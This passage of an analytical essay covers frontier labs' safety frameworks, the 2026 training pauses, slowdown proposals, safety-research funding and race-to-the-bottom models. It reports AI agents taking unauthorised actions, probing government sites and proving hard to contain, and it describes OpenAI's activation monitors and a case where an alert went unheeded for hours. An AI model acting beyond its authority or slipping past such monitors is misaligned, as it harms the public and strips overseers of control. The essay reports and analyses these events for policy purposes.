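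Amodei now uses the argument about capable models to explain why a pause would have made little sense in 2023. He compares studying alignment in that year's models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight and thinks an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk. His comparison may undervalue theory, since Christiano believes his own 2016 description of advanced AI fits today's systems well. Amodei's view of current models also weakens the case for building the next one quickly, because if they already show the behaviour that researchers need to study, researchers don't yet need more capable ones. Amodei seems to accept much of this, since he now wants the whole field to slow down.

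### What other companies copied

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger safeguards to specified levels of capability. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. California's SB 53, a law passed in 2025 with Anthropic's support, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

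The frameworks have had some effect on what companies do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous ability must have safeguards during development, even if the company does not plan to release it. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached this level for cyberattacks. The company slowed the model's development and stopped internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

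Embedded evaluators, a more recent case, are outside specialists who have roughly the same access as employees and check whether a company follows its own safety rules. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to using them without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called them a good idea and said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This is the best evidence that a leading lab can influence its rivals, although Altman also said OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development for weeks, and the attack on Hugging Face had given OpenAI its own reasons to change.

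Competition has also weakened both companies' safety commitments. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the central promise of its scaling policy, which was not to train a model unless it could show in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Anthropic had earlier persuaded other companies to make such promises, but Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training while competitors went ahead would not help anyone.

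In *Anthropic*, his notes on the 2023 statement, Matuschak complained that the statement said nothing about incentives. Founders, funders and employees would all face strong pressure to go faster, and he saw no explanation of how they would resist it. He also asked why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. The spread of frameworks and evaluators answers that question fairly well, but the change of February 2026 suggests he was right to ask about incentives.

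### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, to work out within four years how to align AI much smarter than people. To protect this safety research, it pledged 20% of the computing power it had already secured. The team planned to build an AI about as good as a human alignment researcher and then run it on a very large scale, which only a company with frontier models could attempt.

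Its best-known experiment was designed to test whether people could supervise a system more capable than themselves. No such system existed, so the researchers used a model at about the level of GPT-2 to label training examples for the far more capable GPT-4. With a method that encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own confident answers rather than copy the weaker model's mistakes, it reached nearly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. This was much better than the weaker model, but still below what GPT-4 could do with correct labels.

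In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A few days later Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing about six people familiar with the team, that its share of computing power had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for processors. Altman replied publicly that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

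Even the full pledge was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units, the team would have received 20 units over four years, or an average of five a year. If OpenAI was using 200 units a year by 2025, five would have been 2.5% of the total. The reported shortfall is therefore better evidence of the company's priorities than the 20% figure.

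Of the team's two leaders, Sutskever then founded Safe Superintelligence, while Leike joined Anthropic to continue the same research at another frontier lab. Leike's choice suggests that he blamed OpenAI's priorities for the team's failure and still believed in working at a frontier lab.

### OpenAI's suspensions of 2026

Two years later, OpenAI was spending a good deal more on safety, this time because it had lost control of some of its agents. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), the company announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while staff tested their safeguards in smaller runs.

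OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Small detectors now examine a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to larger AI systems, which investigate what the agent has done. This takes about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors, which happens to match the percentage in the Superalignment pledge. The monitoring is much harder to neglect than a research team that has to ask for processors, because under the new rules nobody may train or evaluate a capable model with tools unless the monitor is running.

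Under OpenAI's rules for the most serious alerts, staff were supposed to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. This standard was not met in the accident of September 20. The monitor detected the agent's behaviour, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have. Staff were unsure whether to stop it, and did so about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert.

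OpenAI then suspended all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and making further attempts to break its own defences. It also abandoned the model involved. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that this was the second pause in three months. Anthropic had interrupted some cybersecurity tests and high-risk training in August after models took unauthorised actions, and had since resumed most of that work, according to Report's *Axios* (2026). According to the same account, specialists at the two companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, many of them undisclosed.

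The September suspension was a serious step, and OpenAI took it without knowing whether its competitors would do anything similar. But it was a response to a fault. The conditions for restarting concerned network security and did not require OpenAI to show that a model had the right goals.

On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Those models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

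Anthropic's point matters because an unreleased model can still help build its successor. If a company keeps its strongest model for its own researchers, it protects the public from misuse but may move faster towards systems it understands even less.

### What the November proposals commit them to

Six days after the Axios report, both companies published plans for slowing down. Amodei's essay asks for a law based on five principles, set out in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and when they release it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and embedded evaluators would check the companies' practices. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Authorities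 could block training or use of a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its abilities.

Anthropic has taken some of these steps without a law requiring them. It has begun working with embedded evaluators. It has delayed the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January 2027, and says it will wait longer if its safety and security work isn't ready. Dozens of technical staff have moved to that work, mostly from the teams that train and run models, and more than 100 others are due to follow. Small-scale research and development continues in the meantime.

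The company will also try its own waiting period, but for only 14 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). During that time, if its researchers have found a new frontier model safe for internal use, they may use it for safety and security work but not to make future models more capable.

A 14-day wait would slow a company much less than a 90-day wait. Suppose a company trains a better model every 90 days, and each one lets its researchers work 30% faster than the one before. If they keep using the old model while they wait, they would lose about 4% of the progress they could have made in those 90 days with a 14-day wait, 15% with a 60-day wait, and 23% with a 90-day wait. So the trial would give people time to examine a new model without slowing the company much. Amodei calls it a small first step.

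OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, co-wrote, proposes two rules for the whole industry. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and could raise those limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. For the first limit, it would have to show that people can reliably monitor what the model does. Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control even of a fully aligned system if its abilities far exceeded human understanding.

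To measure capability, OpenAI suggests perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If it gave one token a probability of 1/4 and the next 1/16, its perplexity over the two is 8, as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. Lower values mean better predictions.

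A shared limit needs a measure that everyone can check. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed shared measures in an essay of November 22, but he concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and doesn't capture the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI published figures for its own models, but they come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

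Altman and Brockman write that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control of its future, and they ask other developers to promise the same. Their statement of principle is strong but contains no number or date that would require OpenAI to stop a particular project. Anthropic's steps are smaller and more definite. It has given a month for its delay and a length for its waiting period, although it alone decides whether to keep to them.

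### If the careful company stops

Both sets of proposals try to address the fear that whoever slows down will fall behind. Anthropic's early history gives that fear some support. The company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and began the present race anyway. Anthropic began offering Claude once the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed.

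In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is now winning the race it wants to slow, and was preparing to go public while calling for the slowdown. He is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but thinks the industry should not be allowed to police itself. Anthropic's lead also makes it harder to justify each new model, because the company can no longer point to a less careful competitor ahead of it and has to argue that one would soon catch up.

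Amodei admits that leading the field also speeds it up. He adds in a footnote that the Race to the Top also works when a company is behind, though less powerfully. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) responds to this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic draws others into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety, and that its idea of good safety is still woefully inadequate. If Anthropic could have much of the same influence from second place, it has less reason to lead. Nobody has measured how much influence a company would lose by dropping back, so Amodei's confidence and Mowshowitz's doubt are both matters of judgement.

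Companies also have options between leading the race and leaving it. OpenAI suspended work twice in 2026 and still had new models on sale by mid-November. Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week pause "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. These pauses show that a company can stop for weeks and remain among the leaders. They don't show whether it could do so after a delay of several years, which some of the slower programmes might need.

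Both companies want others to join any slowdown that long. In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a report on AI that helps to build its successors. The company favoured a pause only if several well-funded labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, agreed to stop on the same terms, Fortune (2026) reported. In a separate report early that month, OpenAI argued that no single lab should decide the pace and that democratic governments must make the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

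Such conditions are reasonable for each company on its own, but together they can ensure that no company stops. Governments have not yet resolved this problem. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and Chinese state media called it an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei argues that tighter controls on chip exports to China would protect the American lead and give companies room to be careful. That might make a slowdown safer for the United States, but it gives China little reason to join one.

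### Racing with better manners

Some critics think the companies are still racing despite all of this. When Anthropic raised the idea of a pause in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that it was "a genuine call to slow down" and thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. Anthropic did not answer questions about how its proposed brake would work, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The training delay that Amodei announced in November partly answers Giansiracusa. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident forced it. But the announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, and the company's new shareholders will expect growth.

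Amodei replies that the Race to the Top means showing that responsible practices are possible and making competitors want to copy them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He cites the revenue and commercial lead Anthropic has given up as evidence of its sincerity. He also agrees with part of the criticism. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that he does not think big technology companies should be trusted to regulate themselves. He also warns that a single company that abandons its voluntary promises could put the public at risk. OpenAI similarly argues for common standards, which would let a company be careful without losing ground to its rivals.

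Those replies are convincing about the need for laws, but they don't answer Mowshowitz's deeper objection. He thinks Amodei has to assume that good engineering and moderate caution can make AI safe enough, and that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Given Christiano's estimate of a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down, either Amodei or Mowshowitz could be right. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. The 2023 statement lists the failure of safety techniques as a key sign of this, but doesn't specify how badly they would have to fail before the company stopped.

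## Who pays for the slower programmes

Anthropic and OpenAI fund safety research from the same revenue and investment that pay for their models. Most of the slower programmes have little or nothing to sell, so they depend on donors, governments or patient investors. They avoid the pressure of launch dates, but each kind of funder wants something in return.

### A result that anyone may use

Suppose a new way to check neural networks would cost $100 million to develop and save ten AI companies $30 million each. Together they would save $300 million, so the work is worth doing. But no single company would spend $100 million to save $30 million, and each would rather wait for another to pay. Economists call such a method a public good. The incentive is even weaker if most of the benefit goes to people who never buy anything from these companies, since protecting them brings in no revenue. One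 company could develop the method and charge for it, but then the developers least worried about safety probably wouldn't buy it.

Companies pay for safety work that improves their own products, and they contribute modest sums to shared research. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, an international fund run by a British government body, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That is less than 0.2% of the $5 billion to $6 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on experiments in a year.

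### Donors

LawZero started with charitable donations reported at US$30 million and later received a grant from the Gates Foundation (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*). The early donors included Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and Schmidt Sciences, which the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy founded. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, also gave money, as did Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which distributes much of the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

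Two early grants to ARC were much smaller. Open Philanthropy gave it $265,000 in 2022. The FTX Foundation, the charity of a cryptocurrency exchange, gave it $1.25 million, almost five times as much. The exchange collapsed that November, and ARC promised to return the grant because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors.

In 2020 MIRI received $7.7 million over two years through Open Philanthropy. It could spend the money on anything that served its mission, so it didn't need a funder's permission to give up its main line of research later that year. In 2021 an anonymous supporter gave MIRI cryptocurrency worth $15.6 million on the condition that it spend no more than $2.5 million of the gift a year until 2025, about a third of what it spent in 2020. The limit gave MIRI several years of security while it looked for a new plan, but prevented it from using the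 gift to expand quickly. By December 2025 MIRI was asking the public for $6 million in its first fundraiser in six years. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Tallinn's money, promised to match the first $1.6 million.

Donors influence research most directly by choosing topics. Open Philanthropy (2025) published a guide for applicants that described 21 areas of technical safety research. A star marked its favourites, and a dagger marked areas where it would set a high bar. It advised anyone considering several areas to avoid the daggers. Its first four entries all have stars:

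- inputs that make language models break their developers' rules
- tests of whether an untrusted AI could sabotage its developers without getting caught
- models with deliberately hidden faults, which researchers use to try out detection methods
- new ways to prevent a model's worst behaviour

All four start from today's kind of language model. Applicants who wanted to run the sabotage tests also had to include a strong "red team", a group that plays the hostile AI.

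Such guidance can prevent much wasted work, because the staff of a large foundation see more proposals than any applicant does. But a researcher who needs a salary will tend to move towards a starred topic even if another looks more promising. When a few foundations provide most of the money, a mistake in their judgement can affect a whole field. MIRI's general support avoided this problem, but it also gave the funder little control over three years of research that failed.

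### Governments

ARIA has set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, which Ammann now directs. Under the current cybersecurity call, ARIA reviews applications every quarter and may fund none of them, pause the call or close it early. These terms let ARIA change course quickly, which suits an agency that has already cancelled one strand of the programme, but they make it harder for a university team to offer a mathematician a three-year job.

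The Alignment Project began in July 2025 with more than £15 million. Its backers include the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud-computing business, Schmidt Sciences and ARIA. The total reached £27 million when OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined. The UK AI Security Institute has chosen 60 projects so far. Dividing the whole amount among them would give an average of £450,000 each, but the true average may be lower because a second round was due to follow.

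One of the 60 grants went to LawZero, for its work on separating facts from claims and making a model's reasoning readable. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore helped to pay for a programme meant to replace their methods. Bengio had joined the project's advisory board, an example of how advisers and applicants overlap in a small field. The institute says that expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals.

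BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* reported that Canada's share of the Alignment Project was only C$1 million. The Government of Canada (2025) nonetheless announced it as an investment that would "ensure economic growth". Fourteen months later the same minister, Evan Solomon, promised up to 150 times as much to LawZero. By then AI had become more capable, and several safety incidents had made the subject more urgent. But LawZero is also based in Montréal, unlike the British-run fund.

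On February 14, 2026, Canada and Germany signed a declaration on AI that named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) describes the aim as stronger "sovereign" abilities and less dependence on other countries' technology. Within days, Solomon said Canada had signed a letter of intent to support LawZero. An unnamed source put the amount under discussion at more than $100 million, according to The Gentle Light's *Ottawa plans major investment in LawZero to support AI safety*. The two governments announced the funding on September 16, seven months after the declaration.

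Canada will contribute up to C$150 million and Germany up to €100 million, according to Mondaq's *Key Takeaways From All In 2026* (2026). TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* values the German contribution at more than C$160 million. Together they come to slightly more than the C$300 million LawZero announced, which seems to be a rounded figure and is also a maximum. Journal du Canada's *Le Canada accélère sur l’intelligence artificielle avec de nouveaux investissements* (2026) describes both contributions as money the governments plan to invest.

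Canada and Germany both expect domestic benefits in return. LawZero will build its own computing facility in Canada with two Canadian companies, Hypertec and 5C, and open an office in Berlin (LawZero, 2026). In the same announcement, Solomon looked forward to AI built "on Canadian terms" and Canada's industry minister mentioned good jobs, while the German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, spoke of technological sovereignty.

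Even if Scientist AI fails, Canada will have a computing centre and more trained researchers. These benefits help explain why governments will pay for a public good that companies won't. The arrangement could also help LawZero find users, since Mondaq expects Canada's preference for safety-first AI to influence what the government buys.

But sovereignty partly conflicts with LawZero's purpose. A method for making AI safe does the most good if American and Chinese companies adopt it too, and Bengio wants a treaty under which countries share the benefits of AI. A minister who has paid for a national advantage may prefer to keep some results within the country. Neither government has announced any such restriction, but the terms of the funding agreements will affect whether results are shared more than speeches will.

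LawZero chose to be a non-profit partly to insulate itself from government pressure, as BetaKit recalled when it reported the new funding. At the rate that Global Trade Alert's *Canada* (2026) used in June, when C$350 million was worth US$246.5 million, C$300 million is about US$211 million. LawZero had raised about US$35 million by April. If the governments pay in full, they will have provided about 86% of the combined total:

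211 / (211 + 35) ≈ 0.86

An independent board can resist a minister's wishes, but it can't easily replace that much money if a later government stops paying.

### Investors

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has raised far more than any of the non-profits. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product* reports that SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, and $2 billion the following year at $32 billion. The investment firm Greenoaks led the second round with $500 million. Andreessen Horowitz and Lightspeed also took part, and Google and Nvidia were among SSI's investors. If the $32 billion included the new money, investors in the second round received about 6% of the company.

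By August 2026 SSI had raised $7 billion, and Nvidia was investing about $5 billion, according to Globes. These figures don't quite fit with the $3 billion SSI had already raised by 2025. If the $7 billion included all of Nvidia's money, SSI would have raised only $2 billion from everyone else. If Nvidia's money came on top, the total would be $12 billion, and about $4 billion would have no known source. The simplest explanation is that SSI added about $4 billion to its earlier $3 billion, and that the Nvidia figure was rounded up or included money not yet paid. The best estimate is therefore $7 billion, though it is uncertain.

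SSI's investors have accepted unusually little information. The Decoder reported that even they had seen only a limited part of the company's research, and it attributed the high valuation to Sutskever's reputation. The investors still expect a profit. For those who invested at a $32 billion valuation to double their money, SSI would have to become worth at least $64 billion. That is hard to imagine without a product, so the reports of pressure for a release are plausible.

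Nvidia and Google have another interest in SSI because they also supply AI chips. Globes expects Nvidia to recover its investment through SSI's purchases of graphics processors. A chip supplier gains when SSI trains larger models, whether or not SSI's safety research has kept up.

Conjecture's funding gave it much less time. Its backers included the founders of the payments company Stripe, FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried, and Daniel Gross, who later co-founded SSI. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, put Conjecture's funding at about $10 million. At $250,000 per employee a year, that would pay 20 people for two years. SSI had just over 50 employees by August 2026. Even at $1 million each a year, $7 billion would pay them for well over a century, so the cost of computing will determine how long SSI's money lasts.

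The table gives the main amounts. For the charitable grants and the investments, it lists only conditions that are public.

| Programme | Funder | Amount | Period | Conditions or expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawZero | Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy, Future of Life Institute and others | About US$30m at first, US$35m by April 2026 | From 2025 | Non-profit research |
| LawZero | Canada and Germany | Up to C$300m (about US$211m) | Announced September 2026, with no public end date | Computing facility in Canada, office in Berlin |
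| Safeguarded AI | British government, through ARIA | £59m | 2024 to late 2027 | ARIA can redirect money and may decline to fund any proposal in a cycle |
| Alignment Project | British-led group of governments, companies and charities | £27m | From July 2025 | Expert review of each project |
| ARC | Open Philanthropy | US$265,000 | 2022 | General support |
| ARC | FTX Foundation | US$1.25m | 2022 | ARC promised to return it |
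| MIRI | Open Philanthropy and a co-funder | US$7.7m | Two years from 2020 | General support |
| MIRI | Anonymous donor | US$15.6m | From 2021 | No more than US$2.5m a year until 2025 |
| Conjecture | Venture investors and individuals | About US$10m | By 2023 | Financial return |
| Safe Superintelligence | Greenoaks, Nvidia, Google and others | US$3bn by 2025, about US$7bn by August 2026 | From September 2024 | Financial return |

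### What the largest companies spend

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion that year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. That is as much as $740 billion in total, an increase of 80%. The comparison with LawZero's government funding, in US dollars, is

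2025: $410 billion / $211 million ≈ 1,940

2026: $740 billion / $211 million ≈ 3,500

In 2025 the four companies spent as much as LawZero's entire grant every four and a half hours. LawZero will presumably spend the grant over several years, so the gap in annual spending is even wider.

These ratios compare very different things. Capital spending buys buildings, chips and power equipment that companies use for years and expect to earn money from. Some of it, such as spending on Amazon's warehouses, has little to do with AI. A research grant mostly pays for salaries and computing time, and theoretical work doesn't cost more because data centres have become larger. A fairer comparison is with OpenAI's reported spending on experiments, which in one year came to about 25 times LawZero's whole grant. That is still a large difference, and it matters most for a programme that wants to train a model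 as capable as OpenAI's.

### How many people work on AI safety

The best recent count of people working on AI safety is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which adds up estimates of the full-time staff at each organisation it lists. It found about 1,100 people, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in other work, such as policy. A similar count for 2022 found about 400. The method probably misses many academics who work on safety part of the time. The total also depends on which employees of frontier labs count as safety staff, since the same person may work on making a model both more honest and more useful.

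No funder publishes a complete figure for spending, but it can be roughly estimated from the headcount. If each person costs between $200,000 and $400,000 a year, including overheads, then 1,100 people cost between $220 million and $440 million. This estimate leaves out large computing bills, and pay at frontier labs can be much higher. Even the top of the range is less than a tenth of what OpenAI alone reportedly spent on experiments. SSI has raised at least 15 times as much, although nobody outside the company knows how much of that goes to safety.

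### Money, people or computing

The Alignment Project's first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The UK AI Security Institute assessed their relevance, feasibility and originality, and the ability of each team, then invited 101 applicants to write full proposals and funded 60. About 700 applications failed at the first stage, and only 41 at the second. This suggests that strong proposals were scarcer than willing applicants, and that doubling the funding wouldn't have doubled the amount of good research. The evidence is not conclusive, because the institute may have chosen the size of its shortlist to suit its budget.

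ARC and theorists like those at MIRI are probably limited more by people than by money. Their work needs little computing, but few mathematicians have the right skills and an interest in the problem, and frontier labs can offer them far higher pay. Hiring could also become difficult for LawZero, which in February planned to grow to more than 200 staff, equal to a third of the technical safety researchers in McAleese's count. LawZero can recruit from the much larger field of machine learning, but newcomers take time to train.

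Computing is a more serious limit for LawZero, and more money would directly relieve it. Suppose it employed 200 people at $250,000 each for two years. That would cost $100 million and leave $111 million of the government funding. At $3 an hour for each AI chip, the remainder would keep about 2,100 chips running continuously for those two years:

$111 million / ($3 × 17,520 hours) ≈ 2,100

LawZero could train a useful test model with 2,100 chips, but not one to match the frontier labs' best. The largest AI data centres have hundreds of thousands of chips. Nvidia's July donation of computing to LawZero will help. Nvidia has also supported SSI, and it will sell chips whichever approach succeeds.

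### Wealth from Anthropic's share listing

Donations may soon increase because of Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match. Some existing donors to the slower programmes also stand to gain. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested.

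A listing makes it much easier to turn such shares into grants. If donors sold $10 billion worth over several years and gave 5% of the proceeds to AI safety, the field would receive $500 million, more than a year of its estimated costs. But the pledges cover charity in general, and donors may prefer global health or other causes. Existing shareholders commonly have to wait about six months after a listing before they can sell, so the new wealth had probably paid for very little safety research by early December.

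The source of the money could also affect which programmes receive it. Donors who still hold Anthropic shares would lose a great deal if governments adopted the halt that MIRI wants, and less if LawZero produced a guardrail that made Anthropic's agents easier to sell. They could support MIRI anyway, and the conflict mostly disappears once they have sold their shares. Until then, research that frontier labs can use will probably attract this money more easily than a campaign to stop those labs.

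## Whether a slower programme can change the outcome

A slower programme could be fully funded and do excellent research yet make no difference if a less careful developer builds very powerful AI first. Industry insiders told Axios in September 2026 that the race between companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety (Mills, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, 2026). If they are right, the value of slower programmes depends on what they can achieve without being the first to build very powerful AI.

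### A race that rewards cutting corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe n teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which here means its skill at building AI. Chance sets it somewhere between 0 and µ. A large µ means that skill matters much more than willingness to take risks. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is

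c − s

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Each team values building a safe AI at 1, a rival building one at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who builds the safe AI, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

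Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

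(ε/µ) × s × e = ε/n, so s = µ/(en)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens if each team knows only its own capability, and if every team knows everyone's. For µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
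| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them both make disaster more likely in this model, but extra teams can slightly reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and µ is large. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

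Knowledge of the teams' capabilities is dangerous because a team can use it to judge when a gamble would benefit it. If everyone knows that the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3. Above that, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake. Frontier labs publish test scores for their models, so their race resembles this case. This gives some support to the secrecy of MIRI and Safe Superintelligence, although Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

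In reality, the team with the higher score can still lose through bad luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allow for this in a contest between two states:

chance that A wins = exp(m × A's score) / (exp(m × A's score) + exp(m × B's score))

In this model, m measures how decisive a small lead is. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and at very high values the better score always wins, as in the original model. Risk generally rises with m, since cutting corners is worthwhile only if a small lead is likely to bring victory. Public knowledge of capabilities is also safer than private knowledge in the model, unless m is high.

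Their main example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb required ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 it was much clearer how to build a bomb, and the American government greatly increased its spending. It later went ahead with the first test although some of its scientists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. AI companies may similarly take more risks if they come to believe that a lead of a few months will decide the outcome.

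### What a losing team can still do

Suppose that a slow team has a capability of 1.4 and insists on a safety level of 0.9, while a fast team has a capability of 1.0 and a safety level of 0.3:

slow team: 1.4 − 0.9 = 0.5

fast team: 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7

The fast team wins, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If luck affects the result and m is 6, the slow team wins 23% of the time, which lowers the risk to 56%. The slow team's care would also matter if the loser's AI could cause a disaster too. But Emery-Xu and colleagues find that all teams tend to choose less safety in such a race, because each bears the full burden of its own caution and gets a smaller share of the benefit.

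The slow team could compete by cutting its safety to 0.69. It would then score 0.71 and win, with a 31% risk of disaster. This is close to the frontier labs' argument for staying in the race, but it assumes that the fast team doesn't react. If both teams know each other's capabilities and enmity is 1, they keep cutting safety to get ahead of each other until the slow team's safety level is only 0.4, equal to its lead in capability. It still wins, but with a 60% chance of disaster. Subsidies for the more careful team may not help much either. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), an analysis of technology races, finds that subsidies do not reliably improve safety when the competitors care about it to a similar degree.

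Alternatively, the slow team could publish a method that makes safety cheaper. Armstrong and colleagues do not consider this, but one can extend their model by writing the score as c − k × s, where k is the cost of safety. It was 1 in the original model. Suppose the slow team's research reduces it to 0.5 but takes so much effort that the team's own score stays at 0.5. The fast team can then double its safety without losing any speed:

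1.0 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7

The slow team still loses, but the chance of disaster falls from 70% to 40%. If the slow team could also use the method in its own system, it would score 1.4 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 and win with a 10% risk of disaster. Most of the slower programmes have no frontier system to use their methods in.

The fast team may instead keep its safety at 0.3 and use the saving to raise its score to 0.85, which leaves the risk at 70%. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains a model by Robert Trager and four co-authors in which competition can produce this result. People who wear seat belts may drive a little faster, but they are usually still safer overall. A company in a race has a stronger reason to use up the gain, because a breakthrough in safety also lets it build a more powerful system at the same risk, so competition can cancel the whole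 benefit.

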